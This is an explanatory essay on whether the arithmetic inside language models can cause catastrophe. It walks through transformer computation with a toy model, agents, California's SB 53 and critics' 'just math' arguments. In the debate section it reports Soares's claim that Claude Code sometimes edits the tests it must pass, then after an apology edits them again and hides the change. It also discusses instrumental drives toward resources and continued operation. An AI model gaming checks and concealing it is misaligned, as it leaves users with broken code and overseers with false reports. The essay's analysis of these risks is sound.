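# Can the Arithmetic Inside Large Language Models Cause a Catastrophe? The "Just Multiplying Numbers" Objection and the Evidence

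## How a language model turns arithmetic into words and actions

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, the opening of a letter or half a line of code, it produces a likely next piece of text, then another, until the response is complete. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, as do newer products that write software or handle someone's email with little supervision. The program consists of a set of instructions and a very large file of numbers called weights. It converts the input text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights.

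On the chip, a language model is a very long series of multiplications and additions. Some critics conclude that it cannot be seriously dangerous because it only performs mathematical operations. The premise of this "just math" objection is very nearly correct. Judging whether the conclusion follows is harder and requires knowing what the multiplications produce and where the results go.

The complete algorithm for training and running a language model fits in 200 lines of plain Python, as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed in February 2026 with his program *microgpt*. He described everything else as efficiency. The program contains no chemistry, no French and nothing about how a bank's computers work. Any information a large model has about these subjects is in its weights.

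### One token's path

The largest of the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has 379 billion weights, which fill 758 gigabytes. Stronger models exist, but this one is a useful example because the team published nearly everything about it.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The K2 model has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, each with a serial number that identifies one row of a table. Each row holds 6,144 numbers. The rest of the computation uses the numbers in the token's row instead of its spelling.

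The list then goes through 61 layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced their basic design, the transformer, for machine translation. Each layer does two jobs.

Each layer begins with attention, which mixes in information from earlier tokens. For example, "bank" should have different numbers after "river" than after "savings". The program multiplies the token's list by three matrices (grids of weights) to get three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. It then compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far by multiplying matching entries and adding the products, which gives one score per token. It scales the scores down slightly, converts them into positive fractions that sum to one, and uses the fractions as proportions for blending the values. Vaswani and colleagues define attention as this weighted sum.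 The K2 model computes it 48 times in parallel in each layer, with different weights each time, and adds the result to the token's list.

The layer's other step, the feed-forward step, processes each token's list separately. The program multiplies the list by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. In the 2017 design the function is max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Newer models mostly use smoother curves for the same purpose. Many of the large ones also divide the feed-forward weights into blocks, called experts, and run only a few for each token. Most layers of the K2 model have 192 experts. For each token, such a layer runs 8 of them, plus one more that always runs. As a result, only about 23.6 billion of the model's 379 billion weights are active for a given token.

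After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the 6,144 numbers into 250,624 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and starts again with the longer text. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes through the layers.

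Developers can adjust the odds with a setting called temperature, a number by which the program divides all the scores before softmax. A lower temperature makes the program choose the highest-scoring option more often. *Kimi K3*, the description that the Beijing company Moonshot AI published alongside its model of the same name, reports test results at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the scores unchanged.

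### A model small enough to check by hand

A simplified example uses two numbers per token and a vocabulary of three tokens, "read", "delete" and "stop", and leaves out attention. Suppose the list (1, 2) reaches the feed-forward step, where the first matrix has the rows (1, -1) and (0.5, 1). The first row gives 1 × 1 + 2 × (-1) = -1, and the second gives 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2.5. Setting negatives to zero changes the result from (-1, 2.5) to (0, 2.5).

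The output matrix has one row for each token. The row for "read" is (1, 0.4), which gives a score of 0 × 1 + 2.5 × 0.4 = 1. The row for "delete" is (0, 0.8), which gives 2, and the row for "stop" is (0, 0), which gives 0. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and "delete" gets about two-thirds. Changing a single weight, the 0.8 in the "delete" row, to 0.2 lowers the score for "delete" to 0.5, which makes "read" the most likely token.

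| Token | Output row | Score | Probability | Probability after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read | (1, 0.4) | 1 | 24.5% | 50.6% |
| delete | (0, 0.8) | 2 | 66.5% | 30.7% |
| stop | (0, 0) | 0 | 9.0% | 18.6% |

Both versions perform the same operations in the same order, so counting the chip's multiplications would not distinguish them. But the most likely output is "delete" in the original version and "read" in the changed one. A program that samples from the changed version's probabilities still has a 30.7% chance of producing "delete" on each run. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 in the original version would raise the chance of "delete" to about 87% without changing any weight.

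The toy example also shows why the description "just multiplying" is incomplete. Without the step that sets negatives to zero, the two matrices would merge into one, with rows (1.2, -0.6), (0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0). Multiplying (1, 2) by this matrix gives the scores 0, 2 and 0, the same as multiplying by the two matrices in turn. Any number of fixed matrices in a row can be merged this way, so sixty-one layers that only multiplied by fixed weights would do no more than one layer.

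Once the toy model includes the zeroing step, no single matrix can reproduce its results. If the input changes from (1, 2) to (-1, -2), a single matrix must reverse the sign of every score, from (1, 2, 0) to (-1, -2, 0). The toy model instead gets (1, -2.5) from its first matrix, which zeroing changes to (1, 0), and its final scores are (1, 0, 0). Zeroing keeps only the first intermediate number here, whereas it kept only the second when the input was (1, 2). The same weights therefore perform different calculations on different inputs, somewhat like an "if" statement in an ordinary program. Attention can't be reduced to a single matrix either, because it multiplies together numbers that are all computed from the text and so change with every sentence.

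This correction to the slogan is valid but small. Replacing a negative number with zero is a very simple operation, and a critic can say "just multiplying, adding and comparing" without weakening the objection. The slogan is also nearly right by number of operations. *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for writing code, treats the computation for softmax in attention as negligible next to the matrix multiplications around it. The non-linear steps are a small share of the work, but multiple layers would be pointless without them. Whether any kind of arithmetic can amount to thought is a separate dispute.

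### How much arithmetic

Each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N active weights needs about 2N operations for every token it processes. This rule of thumb comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). For the K2 model, that is about 47 billion operations per token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 49 billion active weights for the larger of its two models, or about 98 billion operations per token. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active weights out of 2.8 trillion, so a 1,000-token answer takes roughly 208 trillion operations.

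The rule undercounts when the text is long. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its computation per token grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues count it with a separate term of 2 × layers × length of text × width of the list. This term hardly mattered in 2020, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners (2020)*, the paper on GPT-3, left attention out of its totals because it typically used less than 10% of the computation. For the K2 model, the term adds about 6 billion operations per token when the text is 8,192 tokens long, which is still modest beside 47 billion. At the model's maximum length of 512,000 tokens or so, it adds nearly 400 billion, far more than the rest of the computation. *DeepSeek-V4* describes attention as the dominant bottleneck at extreme lengths, and much of that model's design is meant to make attention more efficient.

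A large count of operations sounds impressive, or alternatively sounds like brute force, and it is a poor guide to what a model can do. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists two figures for its model's active weights, 8 billion and 16 billion, against 49 billion for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, and claims performance on a par with it. The comparison comes from the company's own internal tests, so it deserves some caution. But even a rough tie, at a third of the arithmetic or less, means that something other than the number of multiplications sets the level of ability. (Spending more operations on the same model, by having it write more tokens before it answers, is a different lever, and experimenters have measured what it does.)

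### Where the weights come from

Training, rather than a person, sets weights such as the 0.8. It starts from weights with no useful content and repeatedly adjusts them so that the model's probabilities better fit a body of text. In the toy model, suppose the next token in the training text is "read", but the model gave "delete" a probability of 66.5%. That probability should have been zero, so the error is 0.665. The 0.8 weight multiplied an input of 2.5, so 0.665 × 2.5, about 1.66, measures how strongly it pushed the answer the wrong way. With a step size of 0.1, the training program subtracts 0.166 from the weight, reducing it to about 0.63. The program does the corresponding calculation for every other active weight, then goes on to the next token.

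Working out these adjustments takes about twice as many operations as running the model forward, for a total of about 6N operations per token of training text. The K2 team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature in this first stage, called pre-training. At 6N operations per token, that comes to about 2 × 10^24 operations, a 2 followed by 24 zeros.

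The description "it only predicts the next word" comes from pre-training and is accurate for that stage, but developers now continue training after it. The K2 team trained its model on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, then used reinforcement learning to train copies of it in five areas, including web search and the use of software tools. Each copy acted in an environment such as a sandbox (a sealed-off computer), a search engine or a simulated customer. A checking program, the verifier, scored the outcome, and training adjusted the weights to favour whatever had succeeded. The team then merged the five specialised models into one and finished with another round of training on worked demonstrations.

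Other laboratories train their models in similar ways. DeepSeek trained specialist models on examples, then by reinforcement learning, and finally trained a single model to match all their outputs. *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on an earlier Moonshot model, describes reinforcement learning through interaction with real and synthetic environments. A model trained this way still produces one token at a time, but its weights now reflect which sequences of actions completed a task, as well as which words tend to follow which.

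Even for pre-training, we can infer little about a model's calculation from its training target. The essayist Scott Alexander argues this in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. His best example is a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, of how Claude places line breaks in text. The researchers found that the model represents the position in the line as a point on a helix in six-dimensional space and compares quantities by rotating such helices, rather than using something like a table of how often a break follows a given word. The task is narrow, but it is about as pure a case of next-token prediction as there could be, and no engineer had written down the method the model uses.

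### From words to actions

The software around a language model determines what happens after the model produces a token. A chat window displays "delete" for a person to read, but software connected to a mail account can respond to the same token, produced with the same 66.5% probability, by deleting a message.

Connecting a language model to tools takes only ordinary programming. A developer lists the available tools at the start of the text, along with a format for calling them. A program outside the model, often called a harness, checks each output for that format. When it finds a call, such as a command-line instruction, it runs the command and adds the result to the text as further tokens. The model then runs the longer text through its layers and may produce another call, and the cycle repeats until it gives an answer that contains no call. A language model connected to tools in this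 way is called an agent.

Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, says the model can run long software-engineering sessions and operate command-line tools with minimal human oversight. It tells developers to pass the model's earlier reasoning and tool calls back to it in full at each turn. The weights have been public since 27 July 2026, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, and whoever downloads them decides what to connect the model to.

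Much of an agent's safety therefore depends on its permissions, which lie outside the arithmetic. The token "delete" has no effect if the harness can only read mail, but if the harness can do everything the account's owner can, it deletes the message before anyone has checked. A harmful output that seems rare in a single conversation also may not stay rare over a long task. If each step independently had a 1% chance of a harmful action, the chance of at least one in 100 steps would be 1 - 0.99^100, or about 63%. Steps in a real session are not independent, because each result changes the text that the next step starts from, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

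### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic harm means harm on the scale of mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. An agent that deletes the wrong message does some harm, but far less than that. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, sets a more exact threshold in law. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

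The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, will "materially contribute" to a certain scale of loss in a single incident. The wording, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, sets that scale at death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The incident also has to be of a listed kind:

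- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes the risk from information that a model gives out if much the same information is publicly available elsewhere. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. The figure of 50 people is a political choice. An earlier version of the bill, which a committee of the California State Assembly analysed, set it at 100.

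Nothing in the Act depends on whether a model is more than mathematics. It defines a model weight as a "numerical parameter" that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs, and it defines an AI model partly by its outputs, which "can influence physical or virtual environments". The Act uses a count of arithmetic operations only to decide which models it covers, defining a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26. Pre-training the K2 team's largest model took about 2 × 10^24, or 2% of that threshold. An incident with such a model could kill as many people as one with a frontier model and still not meet the statutory definition. The legislature's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

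Human extinction is a catastrophe in this sense, but much smaller losses can be too. The Act's threshold begins at 51 people dead or seriously injured, and the world's population is more than 150 million times that. A property loss of over $1 billion can also meet the threshold, even if nobody is hurt. Evidence that a model could help cause a billion-dollar loss therefore does little to show that extinction is likely, and a good argument that extinction is unlikely does not by itself rule out a billion-dollar cyberattack.

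## What critics mean by "just multiplying numbers"

Critics who say that a language model just multiplies numbers usually add a further claim, for example that the model wants nothing or that it doesn't think, and their objection depends mostly on that claim. The phrase can stand for at least five such claims. One or two would be very reassuring if they were true, but others could be true of a system that kills thousands of people.

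### From "just math" to "not dangerous"

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who opposes the regulation of AI, has repeatedly described the technology as mathematics. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded to Andreessen's bare version of the objection at a conference in San Francisco in November 2024. "Isn't your brain just math?" he asked, as reported by Hays (2024), in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument*. Amodei said that a neuron fires and sums up calculations, so by the same reasoning nobody should have feared Hitler.

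Amodei answers by applying the rule "made of mathematics, therefore harmless" to a case where everybody knows the conclusion is false. A defender of the rule can object that a brain isn't mathematics, only something that mathematics describes. That is a fair point, but it is also true of a computer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to the race towards superintelligent AI, write in *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI is strictly speaking a physical machine whose operations we can describe mathematically. The rule fails even if it is limited to computers, because the computer that guides a missile does nothing but arithmetic.

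Yudkowsky and Soares compare "just math" with "just biochemistry", and illustrate the comparison with a joke picture about surviving a tiger attack by remembering that the tiger is only atoms and reactions. In AMNH's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026), a panel discussion at the American Museum of Natural History in New York on 17 March, one panellist said that a house cat is just biochemistry and can't kill you, but that doesn't make tigers fake. The museum's transcript attributes the line to Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, but it is probably Soares's. Adding the cat improves the comparison because the two animals share a chemistry but only the tiger is dangerous.

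None of this shows that language models are dangerous. Pocket calculators are mathematics too, and because the premise is true of both harmless and harmful things, it can't help anyone tell them apart. Amodei, for example, rejected Andreessen's reasoning but more or less shared his conclusion about the chatbots of the day. He told the same audience that the models of 2024 were not smart or autonomous enough to pose much serious risk. Both men also had money at stake. Amodei runs a company that sells AI models, and Andreessen's firm had invested billions of dollars in other AI companies, including OpenAI and xAI.

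### It is not alive, so it wants nothing

Andreessen's fuller argument is about motives. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) dismisses the killer software that springs to life in films. In its central passage, quoted in AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "profound category error". He argues that animals, including people, got their motives from billions of years of evolution and fighting for survival, a history that AI lacks. AI is "math – code – computers", which people build, own, use and control. He concludes that it has no goals and "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will", a line that Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, singled out as a summary of the essay's main point.

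The essay is a polemic as well as an account of machines. Andreessen told the podcast host Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels. His firm, a16z, hasn't dropped the argument and has since re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation about the essay.

His passage covers only the scenario in which an AI decides on its own to kill people. It leaves out the person who has already decided to kill and uses an AI to do it, a case that the phrase "used by people" if anything suggests. The toaster comparison also makes the argument look stronger than it is, because nobody could use a toaster to write a computer virus, whether or not it was alive.

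Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made a better argument about motives. He argued that evolution gave humans drives to control resources and influence others, and that engineers have no reason to build these drives into machines. He dismissed the story of a robot that goes to fetch coffee and destroys everything in its path, because its makers would have to be talented enough to build it and careless enough to leave out every obvious safeguard. Yampolskiy (2021), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, includes LeCun's argument in a catalogue of objections to AI risk in *AI Risk Skepticism*. He replies that research indicates such drives appear anyway, for game-theoretic and economic reasons. The usual reasoning is that money, access and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a system that pursues some other goal well may pursue these too.

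A much smaller example came up at the museum. Soares said that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, will sometimes edit the tests that a program has to pass instead of writing a program that passes them. When the user objects, the model produces an apology, and may then edit the tests again and hide the change a little better. (The transcript prints the longer version of this story under the name of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. That looks like a mistake, because Schmidt goes on to dispute it and Soares repeats it.)

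Schmidt answered that a model "doesn't set its own objective function", meaning the quantity that training is meant to increase. "We say what it wants," he added, and a user who wants all the steps done should tell the model to do all the steps. When Schmidt promised that the model would then follow them, Soares replied, "Sometimes." Yampolskiy traces this idea, that a machine only carries out its orders, to Ada Lovelace, who wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could do whatever we know how to order it to perform.

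Schmidt is right that developers choose the objective, but when a checking program scores the outcome and training favours whatever succeeded, they haven't specified the method. If the program checks only whether the tests passed, weakening a test succeeds as well as writing working code. This requires neither life nor desire, and the speaker himself called "want" a difficult word. Establishing how often systems take such shortcuts requires experiments, not an anecdote from a stage. Rush, the statistician on the panel, said she saw no goal-directed behaviour in current systems at all.

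If LeCun's claim were true, AI systems would not tend to pursue goals that nobody gave them, so they would be much less likely to evade their developers' control, one of the kinds of incident listed in California's SB 53. This would not reduce the risk of another kind on the list, expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon, because the person asking for help supplies the motive.

### It only predicts the next word

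Schmidt also used the most familiar form of the objection. He said that language models do next-word prediction across a very large number of words, and "that's literally what it's doing". He said they aren't intelligent and that Soares was describing them in human terms. But in the same answer, he credited next-word prediction with "this enormous power", including the beginnings of reasoning. He also proposed red lines. Once systems begin to improve themselves, he expects that humanity will have to decide what to allow and that there will be serious regulation. His argument is therefore that Soares's story depends on discoveries nobody has made yet, not that a next-word predictor is harmless.

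Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, went further in this description but drew nearly the opposite lesson. When the host, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, asked her whether a language model statistically grabs words from other people's internet posts, she called that "absolutely correct". Minutes later she said that people can now die because militaries are feeding AI systems directly into the "kill chain", the series of decisions that leads to a lethal strike.

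In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk from early 2024, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the word "justaism" for the habit of saying that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor, "justa" function approximator or "justa" stochastic parrot, and concluding that an AI takeover is just a science-fiction fantasy. Aaronson, who was then working part-time on safety at OpenAI, separates the question of whether AI will surpass people at every task, or threaten their existence, from the question of whether it will ever "truly think". A person can answer yes to either and no to the other. When a commenter on his blog insisted that GPT only seems to interpret sentences and learn, he replied, in effect, that this would not make its impact on civilization any less real.

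His separation works if "truly think" refers to an inner quality that makes no difference to behaviour. But a critic who says that a model "can't really reason" may instead be predicting that it will fail on problems unlike those in its training text. If that prediction is correct, it would limit the danger, because attacking a well-defended target tends to involve problems nobody has written up.

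The psychologists Hussain, Mata and Wulff adopted Aaronson's label in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (2025). They separate a complaint about how developers train models ("it's just a next-token predictor") from a complaint about machines in general ("it's just a machine").

They answer the complaint about training by arguing that, by the same logic, humans are "just next-child producers". Evolution selected for offspring, and the resulting brain can also do algebra. They admit that the comparison is loose, because our ancestors' environment was potentially richer than any collection of text. It supports only the limited conclusion that a simple objective doesn't have to produce a simple system. They also point out that models now get further training after pre-training, though they concede that pre-training still uses the vast majority of the data and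 computation.

If a critic calls a model "just a machine" because they define cognition as something only humans have, their conclusion follows from the definition. Hussain and colleagues call this position logically valid but unproductive. They compare it with the study of animals, where researchers learned a good deal once they allowed themselves to speak of emotion or self-awareness in other species. A more moderate critic would ask for a lot of evidence, because people are known to see thought in very simple programs, a tendency called the Eliza effect. Hussain and colleagues take this effect seriously, but they also point to the opposite tendency, to regard human thought as too special for anything else to have.

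They write that "the jury is still out" on whether language models think, and they exempt two groups of critics from the charge of justaism. The first group reports specific failures. For example, Berglund and colleagues found in 2024 that models which had learned "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". The second group has a worked-out theory of what the models lack. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a person following rules for manipulating Chinese symbols could produce good answers without understanding Chinese. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller similarly distinguished the form of language from its meaning in 2020.

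These exempted criticisms have very different implications for safety. Searle's could be entirely correct without making a model any safer, because the person in his example gives the same answers whether or not he understands them. If the answers are instructions for a weapon, they are just as usable. Specific failures do limit what a model can do, so they are evidence against danger, but they go out of date. In early 2024, Aaronson said that GPT-4 struggled with the International Mathematical Olympiad. In March 2026, a speaker at the museum cited novel contributions to physics from a newer model, GPT-5.1.

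Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further than Hussain and colleagues. In *Going Whole Hog*, they reject the "Just an X" fallacy, which starts from low-level computational details, and argue that sophisticated language models have understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions. One can reject justaism without accepting all of this. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Street (2025) calls people who accept at least some such descriptions inflationists, and those who accept none deflationists. Deflationists often warn that people who treat a model as a mind may trust it when they shouldn't. Since that is a risk, the warning is a poor reason for reassurance.

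Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay explains why "it predicts the next word" and "it does arithmetic problems" can both be true of a language model. He thinks people who see a contradiction are confusing levels of description. Neuroscientists increasingly favour a theory called predictive coding, in which the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its connections when the prediction is wrong. A child may learn addition partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But an adult adding up a bill is carrying the one, not guessing what a teacher would say. At a lower level, the adult's brain cells are doing something stranger, which the adult never notices. Alexander places a language model's training, its working methods and the helices inside it on the same three levels.

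The comparison depends on predictive coding, a theory that could turn out to be wrong or incomplete. Alexander calls it a very close but inexact match for next-token prediction, and acknowledges that some differences between brains and models may be important. His point about levels would hold even if the theory were wrong, because the line-break study doesn't depend on any theory of the brain.

Another reply, aimed at the word "predict", is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. The museum's transcript again credits Callison-Burch, but the speaker is again probably Soares. Tycho Brahe looked at the sky and wrote down where Mars was. A program that has to predict the next entry in his journal can't look at the sky, so to do it well it needs the laws of planetary motion, which Johannes Kepler found in the data and Brahe never did. The speaker left open whether present models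 can do anything like this, but the example shows that a system trained to predict human writing could, in principle, go beyond the people who wrote it.

### We know exactly what it does

At the museum, Cynthia Rush, a statistician at Columbia University, stated the objection most plainly. Tyson asked her whether superintelligence was realistic and whether it would kill us all. She said that anything seems possible, but that a mathematical equation leads from a question to ChatGPT's answer, and "it's still math at the bottom". She found it hard to see this becoming very dangerous, at least in the short term, because "there's a lot of steps".

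Later in the evening, Rush objected to Soares's description of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, as trying to find out what is in its head. She said "there is no mind there" and that we already know exactly what is happening, because we could write the equation down. She acknowledged that it would fill a stack of paper a mile high and that it is complex, non-linear and hard to match with human concepts.

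If anything, she underestimated how much paper it would take. At 1,000 weights to a sheet and a tenth of a millimetre per sheet, the K2 model's 379 billion weights would make a stack about 24 miles high. The printout would be correct and complete, and a reader could use it to calculate the model's probabilities for any input by hand, but could not tell by looking at it which inputs lead to a harmful output.

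This further knowledge is available for a small enough model, such as the toy model that chose between "read", "delete" and "stop". If its two input numbers are a and b, the zeroing step produces two intermediate numbers, p = max(0, a - b) and q = max(0, 0.5a + b). The score for "read" is p + 0.4q and the score for "delete" is 0.8q, so "delete" scores higher than "read" when 0.4q is greater than p. For positive a, this happens when b is more than four-sevenths of a. The input (1, 2) is well inside that range, while (1, 0.5) is just outside it and gives "read".

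The four-sevenths rule follows from the weights, but knowing it is different from knowing the weights, because the rule lets someone say in advance which inputs are hazardous. Deriving it took a few lines of algebra because the toy model has only two zeroing steps. Each step either zeroes its number or leaves it unchanged, so there are at most four cases. Each additional step can double the number of cases, so 300 steps could produce 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, and a large model has far more than 300 non-linear steps. Nobody has worked out a rule of this kind for everything a large model does.

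Researchers are looking for partial explanations of how a model's arithmetic produces its behaviour. Alexander describes the work as very hard and says that one team, at Anthropic, produces most of the headline results. The team's study of line breaks shows that such explanations are possible, but it covers only one narrow habit of one model. Yudkowsky and Soares say that we understand how an AI's simple parts produce its behaviour less well than we understand how the molecules in a neuron add up to thought. They think the missing knowledge could exist, and they see nothing mystical about the gap.

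Rush accepts that people find the model's reasoning hard to interpret, and Soares would accept that the equation exists. They disagree about how reassuring the equation is, and Soares has the better case. He imagined nuclear plant engineers saying that one team is trying to find out what is going on inside the plant and another is measuring whether it is currently exploding. Schmidt, who is far more optimistic, made a similar point about testing. He said that new abilities emerge in these systems that nobody knows how to test for, so a model will cause problems after release, which the company then corrects.

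Understanding what the weights have learned would be reassuring because developers could then check a model for dangerous behaviour before release, much as engineers check the load on a bridge. But Rush described exact knowledge of the elementary operation, which doesn't make such checks possible.

Her remark about steps is a separate and more serious argument. Suppose a catastrophe requires ten things to go wrong in turn, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%, even though each step is likely. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, making the same point that doomsday scenarios depend on a long series of conditions, and a failure at any point stops the disaster.

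The calculation applies to one route at a time, and several routes to the same harm would raise its total probability. Yampolskiy claims that there are infinitely many routes, which is no more informative than saying that there are many steps. To get further, somebody has to list the steps and examine them. The argument also doesn't depend on AI running on arithmetic, since it would apply equally to a human plot, which also has to get through every step. Rush limited the argument to the short term, and how long it holds depends on how quickly the steps become easier.

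### It only produces text

Many people find it hard to fear a chatbot's output because it is just words on a screen. Amodei also objected to this view in 2024, criticising the assumption that models are, and always will be, chatbots with limited abilities. He said that people laugh when a chatbot says something unpredictable, but that agents would need to be better controlled than chatbots.

Yampolskiy's catalogue includes an older, related claim that AI can't hurt us because it has no body. He answers that a system with internet access can affect the world through hired help, digital currencies, connected devices, infrastructure or even companies that synthesise DNA. He was writing in 2021, before ChatGPT, and was listing possibilities rather than recorded events. Yudkowsky and Soares reduce the answer to two routes, outputs that people read and outputs that go to machines.

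Text alone can do harm if it tells readers how to do something dangerous. Callison-Burch said at the museum that developers train models not to give information to someone who wants to make drugs or weapons. Such training would be pointless if text were harmless. A sceptic can still reasonably ask for measurements of how much a model's text adds to what people can find in a library or with a search engine.

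Rush doubted that a bigger network trained on more data would ever pursue goals, remember things or take actions. She said that would take "outside scaffolding", meaning separate engineering around the model. She was right, but her point is less comforting than it may sound, because developers already build such scaffolding. It is called a harness, and it can send a model's outputs to other machines. Asked about 2030, Rush imagined that models might get closer to carrying out an instruction such as "achieve this objective", and gave help with emails as an example. Products that handle email with little supervision were on sale well before 2030.

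Weapons are the extreme case. Schmidt chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon, when it drew up principles for AI in warfare. The board wanted any automation of lethal force to be tested beforehand, limited in time and space, and overseen by a human who knew what was going to happen. It wanted these limits because AI made too many mistakes, and Schmidt said he believed it still did. His two positions are fairly consistent, because a system can kill the wrong people without being intelligent, and a less intelligent system may be worse at recognizing whom it shouldn't kill.

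The claim that a model "only produces text" describes a chat window fairly well, if we ignore what the reader does with the text, but it is false of an agent, because other software carries out some of the agent's output as actions. The claim would be a strong reason for calm if it were true of how people use the models.

### To restrict it is to restrict mathematics

The remaining claim is about law. In March 2024, Andreessen posted that "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips" (quoted in Hays). The year before, he had called the regulation of "AI (math)" the foundation of a new totalitarianism. He seems to think that a government that forbids a calculation has begun to police knowledge, and that this is worse than whatever the calculation might do.

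The objection predates ChatGPT, and Yampolskiy's 2021 catalogue lists it under "AI Doesn't Exist". The sceptics he describes argue that recent progress is only a development in statistics, particularly in matrix multiplication and gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training), and that calls to regulate AI are therefore absurd. Yampolskiy replies that criminal behaviour is also an interaction of neurotransmitters and ion channels, so by the same reasoning it would be questionable to criminalise it.

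Yampolskiy isn't neutral. He calls some of his opponents deniers, compares them with people who reject climate science, and answers most of the objections he lists with a retort rather than an examination. This particular retort does rebut the inference he describes, because legislators regulate conduct and its effects, whatever the conduct physically consists of. It doesn't address the practical worry that a rule about models would be hard to enforce or would restrict a lot of harmless research.

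Emily Bender, the linguist whose work Hussain and colleagues exempted, still defends part of the claim that AI doesn't exist. Voices of VR (2026) quotes her June 2026 encyclopedia entry, in which she writes that no coherent set of technologies corresponds to the name "artificial intelligence" and that none of the products sold under it lives up to the claims, but that the idea has had an enormous effect on the world. Her complaint is about the label and the marketing behind it, and a legislature could address that by naming the systems it means.

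Rewording a law is less likely to satisfy Andreessen, because he objects to the restriction itself. His objection also doesn't depend on how dangerous models are, since someone could believe that a model might help to kill a million people and still think that laws against calculations are unworkable or tyrannical. The history of earlier dual-use technologies is better evidence of whether they are than the word "math".

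## The argument that capability matters and the substrate does not

"Just math" is a poor reason for calm, but that doesn't make language models dangerous, so people who worry about them need an argument of their own. The usual one is that danger depends on a system's capability, meaning what it can reliably get done. Its substrate, meaning what it is made of and the elementary operations it runs on, is supposed not to matter. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

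1. A computer system affects the world through its outputs and through what people or machines do with them.
2. Which output follows from which input depends on the function the system computes, whatever material computes it.
3. Some functions are enough to cause catastrophic harm, given enough access and weak enough defences.
4. Therefore, to judge whether a model is dangerous, we have to ask which functions it computes, what it has access to and what defends against it. That it works by arithmetic doesn't answer the question.

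Here, a function is a rule that gives an output for every input. The toy model computes a function that takes two numbers and gives three probabilities. A large language model computes one that takes a text and gives a probability for every possible next token.

All three premises are true or nearly so. But premise 3 is true for a fairly trivial reason, and most of the serious disagreement is about its conditions, namely access and defences.

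### Outputs and what they reach

A data centre uses electricity and gives off heat even if the model inside it produces gibberish, but nearly all of the model's other effects on the world come through its outputs. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a machine whose outputs reach people or robots is just as capable of affecting the world as their reader, whose brain has only electrical signals to work with.

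"Just as capable" is too strong, because a person has hands and usually a bank account, while a model can act only through the connections somebody has given it.

### The same function in different materials

The philosophical idea behind premise 2 is multiple realizability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* defines as the thesis that many distinct physical kinds can realize a single mental kind. The common example is pain, which a person and an octopus might both feel although their nervous systems have little in common. According to the same entry, Hilary Putnam brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in the 1960s. Philosophers used it against the theory that mental states are identical to brain states.

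The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* says that memory is probably multiply realizable but water is not. Multiple realizability is controversial even for minds. By 1972, Jaegwon Kim and David Lewis had objected that the supposedly different realizers might have something in common.

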